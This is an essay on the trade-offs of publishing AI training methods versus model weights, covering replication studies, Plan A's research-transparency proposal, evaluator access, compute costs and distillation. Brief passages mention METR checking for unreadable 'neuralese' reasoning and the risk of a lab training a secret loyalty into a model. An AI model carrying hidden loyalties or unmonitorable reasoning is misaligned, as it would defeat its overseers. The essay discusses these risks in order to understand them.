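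These studies needed the training data more than the training code, and some also needed the weights. If a lab published its data and recipe but kept its weights, outsiders could do only part of this work. They could search the data for test questions and then ask the model those questions online, but they couldn't examine its internal representations.

The research group EleutherAI has provided a better example of what publishing training methods adds. In 2023 it released Pythia, a family of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on public text in the same order, and published the code and checkpoints. Its researchers then repeated the last part of training for several models, with masculine pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones, and found that the models scored lower on a test of gender bias. Researchers couldn't have run this experiment with only the finished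 weights, because it required returning to an earlier checkpoint and training again on nearly the same data.

Pythia's models were small, and hardly anyone could afford to repeat a frontier training run to check it. Customers can test many of a company's claims by using the model, but they can't tell from its answers why it behaves as it does, or whether it would have done as well on questions it had never seen. Outsiders can investigate some of this without repeating the whole run, by searching the training data or trying one part of the training method on a small model.

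In 2015, John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, was the first to draw public attention to the lack of peer-reviewed studies from Theranos, a blood-testing company whose data turned out to be fraudulent. In a preprint posted in July 2026, he and his colleagues tried to measure how much AI companies publish. They identified all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They then searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, and kept those with a company researcher as first or last author, which suggests that the company did much of the work.

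A study of unicorn companies found 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. At OpenAI, a company of about 4,500 people, only eight had written five or more of the qualifying papers. The unicorns together produced about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025. Chinese companies published more than American ones.

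The study did not count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies now use to announce their models and release code. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, calls this the "blogification" of research. He thinks it matters less where a company publishes than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its work and build on it. The sample also leaves out Google and Meta, which are not start-ups. And a company that builds a product on someone else's model may have few methods to publish. So the study shows that most of these companies contribute little to the scientific literature, but not how much they disclose about their methods. Counting technical reports would raise the totals, but it would not necessarily show that companies disclose much about their methods. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, is very long but contains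 almost nothing about training.

Abdalla explained the result more simply, saying that a company's job is to make money, not to advance science. That explains why companies don't publish, but their claims are still just as hard to check.

### Spreading power more widely

In October 2023 Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness, which LeCun and many other researchers, executives and campaigners signed. The signatories argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that relying on a few companies to keep tight control of the main models would be naive or dangerous. They hoped that openness would support independent researchers, make developers more accountable and help new companies enter the market. They called for a range of approaches, from open source to open science, but did not specify which parts of a model a lab should release.

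The table separates what weights and methods each contribute to aims like these.

| Aim | Weights | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model without depending on its maker | Necessary | Little help |
| Adapting a model to a neglected language or profession | Necessary | Some help |
| Finding out why a model behaves as it does | Some help | Necessary for many questions |
| Training a competing model from scratch | Little help | Very helpful, with enough computing power |

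Landay gives the example of a 2026 export-control order from the US Commerce Department that forced Anthropic to take two of its models fully offline. He warns that governments could use access to such models as a bargaining chip. Customers with a copy of the weights could have kept using the models. A paper explaining how Anthropic trained them would not have helped customers without the weights that week, and probably not that year.

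Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing models, has supported publishing both weights and methods. It hosts weights for anyone to download, and it organized BigScience, a collaboration of about a thousand researchers that trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022 and published detailed accounts of its data and training. EleutherAI's case for openness depends more on methods, because it wants people outside the large companies to be able to study how a model learns. Landay says that someone who can only download a model can't see how its developer built it or what data it was trained on. He calls releasing only the weights "open distribution", and thinks that relying on Chinese open-weight models would merely replace one group of closed labs with another.

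Publishing a training recipe spreads power only to those who can afford to use it. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, asks where the money for training would come from. He writes that programmers can donate the labour behind open-source software, but that hardware and energy are not so easily donated. He is writing about open weights, and the problem is worse for methods, since everyone who uses a recipe has to pay for a training run. Even a complete recipe for a frontier model might increase the number of companies able to build one from a handful to a dozen or two.

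A dozen competitors would still be harder for one company or government to control than three. Landay wants universities to build and study leading-edge systems themselves. This would take a lot of public money, but it would put published methods to use outside industry. Artzi is wary of everyone's motives, including his own. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia can sell chips to more customers if more organizations train models. Hugging Face's business depends on sharing, and academics like Artzi need open models for their research.

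### Transparency between rivals

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, released *Plan A* in July 2026. *Plan A* proposes that the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither has to neglect safety for fear that the other will get ahead. Under what it calls "total research transparency", each country could see all of the other's AI research, and if it objected to something, the two would discuss it and perhaps ban it. Some people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe want to keep research private instead, as MIRI decided to do in 2018.

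Under *Plan A*, labs would withhold model weights and publish their methods. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, discusses the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026). Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, architecture designs and the curves that show how performance improves with scale, and could run any experiment that a lab's researchers can run. Customers' data would stay private, and the weights would stay locked away, even from the lab's own researchers.

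Cotra likes this mainly because of experience with a report that METR published in May 2026 on the risk of people losing control of AI. METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for the report, and every question needed an obvious connection to that risk. METR could ask whether the companies used architectures that let a model think in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read the way they read English, but it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. That was a problem because the science of alignment is so young that nobody can list in advance all the details that will turn out to matter. The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a few people at METR could see and discuss all of it. When METR could finally talk to more people, they raised many new considerations.

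Open methods would also make rules easier to enforce. If the labs had agreed to avoid a dangerous training practice, outsiders could check the code to see whether a lab was using it. Researchers at competing companies would be especially good at this, since they have the expertise and would like to catch a rival cheating. Openness would also make it much harder for a company to train a secret loyalty to itself into a model that governments or armies depend on.

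Cotra admits that this is a lot to ask. The companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China, which is nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner recommends. Companies and countries outside the agreement could also use the methods. *Plan A* accepts these drawbacks in return for joint regulation, but a lab that published everything today would get neither regulation nor its rivals' methods. The plan is therefore a good argument for publishing under an enforceable agreement, but a much weaker one for a single lab publishing alone.

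### Private disclosure instead of publication

Cotra expects the world will probably have to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors. A lab can show its methods in confidence to an evaluator or regulator, who checks them for dangers without passing them to competitors. The EU's AI Act already provides for some of this. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' design, training process and training compute, and to give the documentation to the AI Office on request, with protection for trade secrets.

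Sharing methods confidentially with a few evaluators could meet many of the safety concerns with far fewer drawbacks than publication, but it would not help outside researchers build on the work or new companies compete. It also relies on those evaluators to notice what a whole scientific field might notice, and on the lab to let them report it. Ioannidis and his colleagues rejected a similar substitute in a 2019 study of health start-ups. According to Healthcare Dive, they wrote that confidential sharing with investors or regulators "cannot replace more open scrutiny by the scientific community".

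In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, weeks after promising them independence (summarized in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies were mainly worried that evaluators working inside one lab would take its trade secrets to another. The ideas discussed included having lab staff watch the evaluators and forbidding anyone to work at two labs at once.

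Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. According to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by October 8.

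A company can reasonably ask an evaluator not to print its training code. But a safety problem may lie in the training method itself, and then the evaluator can't explain the problem without revealing some of what the company wants to hide. Sometimes a short public statement is enough. Cotra, for example, was able to write that none of the four companies used neuralese architectures. Readers learn something important about safety from this and competitors learn very little, although the claim rests on the companies' own answers.

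## How far published methods carry capability without the weights

The good or harm a published method does depends partly on how much it helps someone who has to train the model from scratch. OpenAI, for example, published most of GPT-3's training method in May 2020 but kept the weights. Two years later, Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traced how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread.

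### GPT-3 and its imitators

DeepMind produced a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but kept the weights private. Nobody shared a model as good as GPT-3 until 23 months after the paper, when Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy, and researchers had to apply for the weights. EleutherAI also tried to copy GPT-3 and borrowed its published settings, but got only as far as a model with 20 billion parameters.

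Cottier concluded that most groups mainly lacked computing power, followed by expertise in training large models. Data cost much less, and most of the necessary ideas became public. He estimated that a team with about $10 million for computing needed only about four people, with two years' combined experience of large models. A team with $2 million couldn't afford many mistakes, so it needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had.

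DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they had not realized how useful much larger language models would be, or how predictable the gains from size would be. The results in OpenAI's paper may have mattered more to these rivals than the training method, and OpenAI could hardly have hidden the results while selling the model.

Cottier also guessed that publishing GPT-3's settings saved an imitator about 8% of its computing costs, and that if OpenAI had published the training code too, EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner and Meta about two weeks sooner. This fits the idea of a "Goldilocks zone", since the code would have helped EleutherAI, the weaker group, more than Meta.

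Cottier estimated that if nobody had published GPT-3 or the scaling research behind it, another developer would have discovered one or the other in about six months. He was 90% confident that it would have taken between one and 18 months. He also estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine. He thought both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but didn't estimate by how much. A delay of a few months matters much more if the whole head start is six months than if a rival needs two years to raise the money.

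### The cost of training and the cost of running

Cottier's figures also show how much more it takes to rebuild a model than to run one. BLOOM, the similar-sized model from BigScience, was free to download.

| | Rebuilding GPT-3, as Meta did | Running BLOOM for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | About $6 million, including trial and error | About $240 |
| People | A core team of 11 | One very good computer science graduate, after three months' work |
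| Result | A set of weights | About 150 million words |

The money needed for one rebuilding project would keep a copy of BLOOM running for 68 years. A lone criminal in 2022 could therefore have made use of a model's weights but would have found its published training methods almost useless. The difference is much smaller for an organization that wants to use a model on a huge scale. Cottier estimated that the computing for the largest viable deployment would cost about a fifth as much as developing the model.

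Better training methods reduce the first of these costs every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single measure of capability, *C*. They assumed that it rises with the logarithm of training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *e*<sup>Δ*b*/*k*</sup>. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Llama models and Δ*b* at 0.297 a year from frontier models, which gives a factor of about 6. This estimate is very uncertain, and the factor ranged from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama family they used for *k*.

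An earlier, widely cited estimate was about threefold a year. The next table applies both rates to Meta's $6 million, ignoring any fall in chip prices.

| Date | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | $6 million | $6 million |
| May 2023 | $2 million | $1 million |
| May 2024 | $670,000 | $170,000 |
| May 2026 | $74,000 | $4,600 |

Real projects would cost more than this, because salaries and the cost of failed experiments don't fall as fast. But a small company, and perhaps a determined individual, should by now be able to rebuild a model that only a large company could rebuild in 2022. Outsiders only get these savings if somebody publishes the better methods or they work them out themselves, so keeping the methods secret can slow the fall in costs.

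The rate may be higher for people catching up with an existing model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the forum version of the paper objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor methods. Later developers could easily match such inefficient models with less compute.

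Small groups may also benefit less than these averages suggest, because some methods improve efficiency more at larger scales and so give the largest benefit to groups with the most computing power. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments in which the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older architecture, in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 28 times as efficient at 10<sup>17</sup>. By extrapolation, it was about 91 times as efficient at the scale Google used in 2017.

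On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published a record of the company's pretraining results (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $140 million, far less than the $1–10 billion that the GovAI report had cited as a projection for frontier training.

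Kaplan attributed the recent growth in capabilities mainly to better algorithms. According to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thought a developer might even stay at the frontier without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one training run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource, since labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A published method therefore can't replace a large computing budget, but the final training run is a smaller obstacle than many people had assumed.

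This complicates *Plan A*, the proposal to publish all methods while governments monitor large computing clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to use the published methods, if they aren't already. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more.

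### AlphaFold 3, o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Three later systems show how quickly others followed when developers disclosed different amounts.

| System | What the developer disclosed at first | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind, May 2024), which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together | A detailed paper with an outline of the program, but no code or weights | Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery released similar models within about six months |
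| o1 (OpenAI, September 2024), the first widely available reasoning model | The general approach and test results | DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model in November, and Google did in December |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), a reasoning model | The weights and a detailed paper, but not the training data or full training code | Small reproductions appeared within days, and larger ones within months |

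DeepMind published its AlphaFold 3 paper in *Nature* without the code, and many biologists were angry that they couldn't check the results. In November 2024, DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights. By then, several companies had rebuilt much of the system from the paper. They had some advantages that imitators of a language model lack. Protein structures are in a public database, the training run was fairly small, and the code for AlphaFold 2 was already public. But a small academic team had earlier come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 itself within seven months of its release, despite limited public information, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

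OpenAI disclosed much less about o1. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step, and that performance improved with more training and with more time to think. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Competitors still had their own versions within months, and Epoch AI notes that some used several times less training compute. Rumours of OpenAI's project had circulated since November 2023, ten months before the release. Rivals may have learned what they needed by using o1, or they may not have thought the idea worth a large investment until they saw how well it worked.

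DeepSeek described its method in enough detail for a competent group to try it. For each problem, the model writes several answers, and a program gives each one a reward, *r*, for being correct. The training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, *A*, compared with the rest of the group:

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

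If one answer out of four is right, it gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones get about −0.6 each. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had used this general approach to teach a small model to solve number puzzles for less than $30 of computing. Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct the missing data and code.

Reproducing DeepSeek's full results was harder. When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the method to a model with 32 billion parameters, it scored 30% on a competition mathematics exam. DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of that size. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. They reached 50% after making four changes of their own, and in March 2025 they published the changes, data and code, which other groups could then build on.

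These groups began with language models whose weights were already public, usually from Alibaba's Qwen family, so they only had to repeat the last part of the training. Someone with DeepSeek's paper but no weights would first have had to train a base model. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for its own base model, V3, cost about $5.6 million in computing, not counting earlier research and experiments.

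DeepSeek's reports usually give the architecture, the number of parameters, the amount of training text, many of the settings and the order of the training steps. The company has also released some of its code for efficient training, but not its training data or the code that selects and cleans the data. Alibaba and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, have published reports on major models with similar gaps. These relatively open companies still disclose much less than the makers of OLMo. Their policies can also change. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba had been leaning towards closed releases.

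None of these cases isolates the effect of publication, so o1 doesn't show that secrecy fails. DeepSeek had described the reinforcement learning method behind R1 in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1, and might have built R1 anyway. Researchers also spread ideas when they change jobs or talk to friends at other labs, and some of the systems were harder to copy than others. Measuring what a paper adds would require a published and an unpublished discovery that were equally difficult, attracted the same rumours, and came from labs that lost the same number of staff to rivals, and nobody has found such a pair.

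### Copying a lab with ten times the compute

A lab with much less compute than the leaders may not catch up even if it copies every good idea. Epoch AI considered labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, including many Chinese developers and makers of open models. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of these labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Labs with less compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. But these approaches close the gap only if they help the smaller labs more than they help the leaders.

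Small labs probably don't have an advantage in inventing better methods. Limited resources may push them to take risks on efficient designs, but testing an idea takes a lot of compute, and the richest labs can also pay for the best researchers.

Copying saves the cost of discovery, but Epoch AI doubts that the savings make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Even if a poorer lab understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. The leaders can also read their rivals' papers, and they gain more from some ideas because they train on a larger scale. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they still need to experiment despite the information they can already get.

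The leading labs hide most of their methods, so that last piece of evidence from Epoch AI doesn't show how far a full recipe would narrow the gap. Epoch AI is probably right that a full recipe wouldn't close the gap entirely, but it would spare a competitor more experiments than hints and gossip do, especially if it listed what had failed. And someone who only wants a model as dangerous as last year's best doesn't need to overtake the leading labs.

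Epoch AI judged distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, the most promising of the three. It estimated, with low confidence, that distillation could make training several times more efficient. People have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from conversations with Claude. Distilled models can still fall short of the original, especially when they are small. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation requires access to the stronger model but not to its training methods, so others can still distill a model that a lab sells, even if the lab keeps those methods secret.

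### How much the labs still hide

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, argued in 2026 that AI companies don't have many important algorithmic secrets. He pointed out that open-weight models were not far behind closed ones, although their makers had less compute and worse data. He guessed that all of a company's private information would be about as useful to him as seeing public information and industry gossip two and a half months early. But he was considering what would help him make AI safe, and a trick that halves training costs could be worth a fortune to a competitor without mattering much to him. He acknowledged that open-weight developers had probably relied heavily on distillation, which would make their methods look better than they are.

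*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) offers good evidence on the other side. It separates the effects of scale, shared technical progress and techniques particular to one developer, and finds that private techniques contributed about as much as shared ones to gains in efficiency. Private techniques mattered more for making smaller models that perform well for their cost than for improving the most capable models. This should worry anyone concerned about misuse, since those smaller models are the ones that people with little money could train.

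Anthropic behaves as though it has valuable secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company also believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on remarks by Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish admitted that revealing even the rough amount of training compute hurt the company's competitive position.

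If Anthropic is right about its efficiency, a complete training recipe for Claude would help a rival more today than the GPT-3 recipe did in 2020, when the strongest rivals mostly lacked the conviction to build such a large model.

### AI agents that rebuild research from papers

AI agents may be removing the second obstacle on Cottier's list, expertise. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. When the original researchers had released code, data and weights, the best agent succeeded 41% of the time. The best rate was 27% when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and 15% when there was no code and the agent had to write it from the paper.

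The three groups contained different papers, so missing files may not explain the whole difference between them. Failed attempts usually did not run out of computing time, and on average they used 29% of the time allowed. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A more careful agent might do much better, and Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest models. For comparison, human researchers in an earlier effort reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the original code.

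AI agents' scores on tests of reproducing research have risen quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the best agent scored 27% at replicating machine-learning papers, compared with 41% for people on the same subset. Another test, CORE-Bench, measures whether agents can rerun code that researchers have already released. The top agent of 2024 scored 21% on its hardest tasks. By late 2025 a newer model had reached 78%, and the people who run the test now consider it solved.

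Papers leave things out, so an agent also has to guess well. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model called Faraday to do this. They removed one results figure from each paper and gave Faraday an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate it by running a smaller version of the experiment. Faraday, which used OpenAI's Codex to write code, did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on. Another AI did most of the grading, though human experts who checked it broadly agreed. A fairly small model therefore seems able to learn some of the judgement that researchers use to fill gaps in a paper.

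These experiments are tiny compared with a frontier training run. The largest budget in RECLAIM was 96 hours on one H100 chip, or $192 at the price Salunkhe and colleagues used. Cottier thought a team copying GPT-3 needed people who knew how to train very large networks efficiently and find faults. A test on a single chip can't show whether an agent could do that across thousands of chips.
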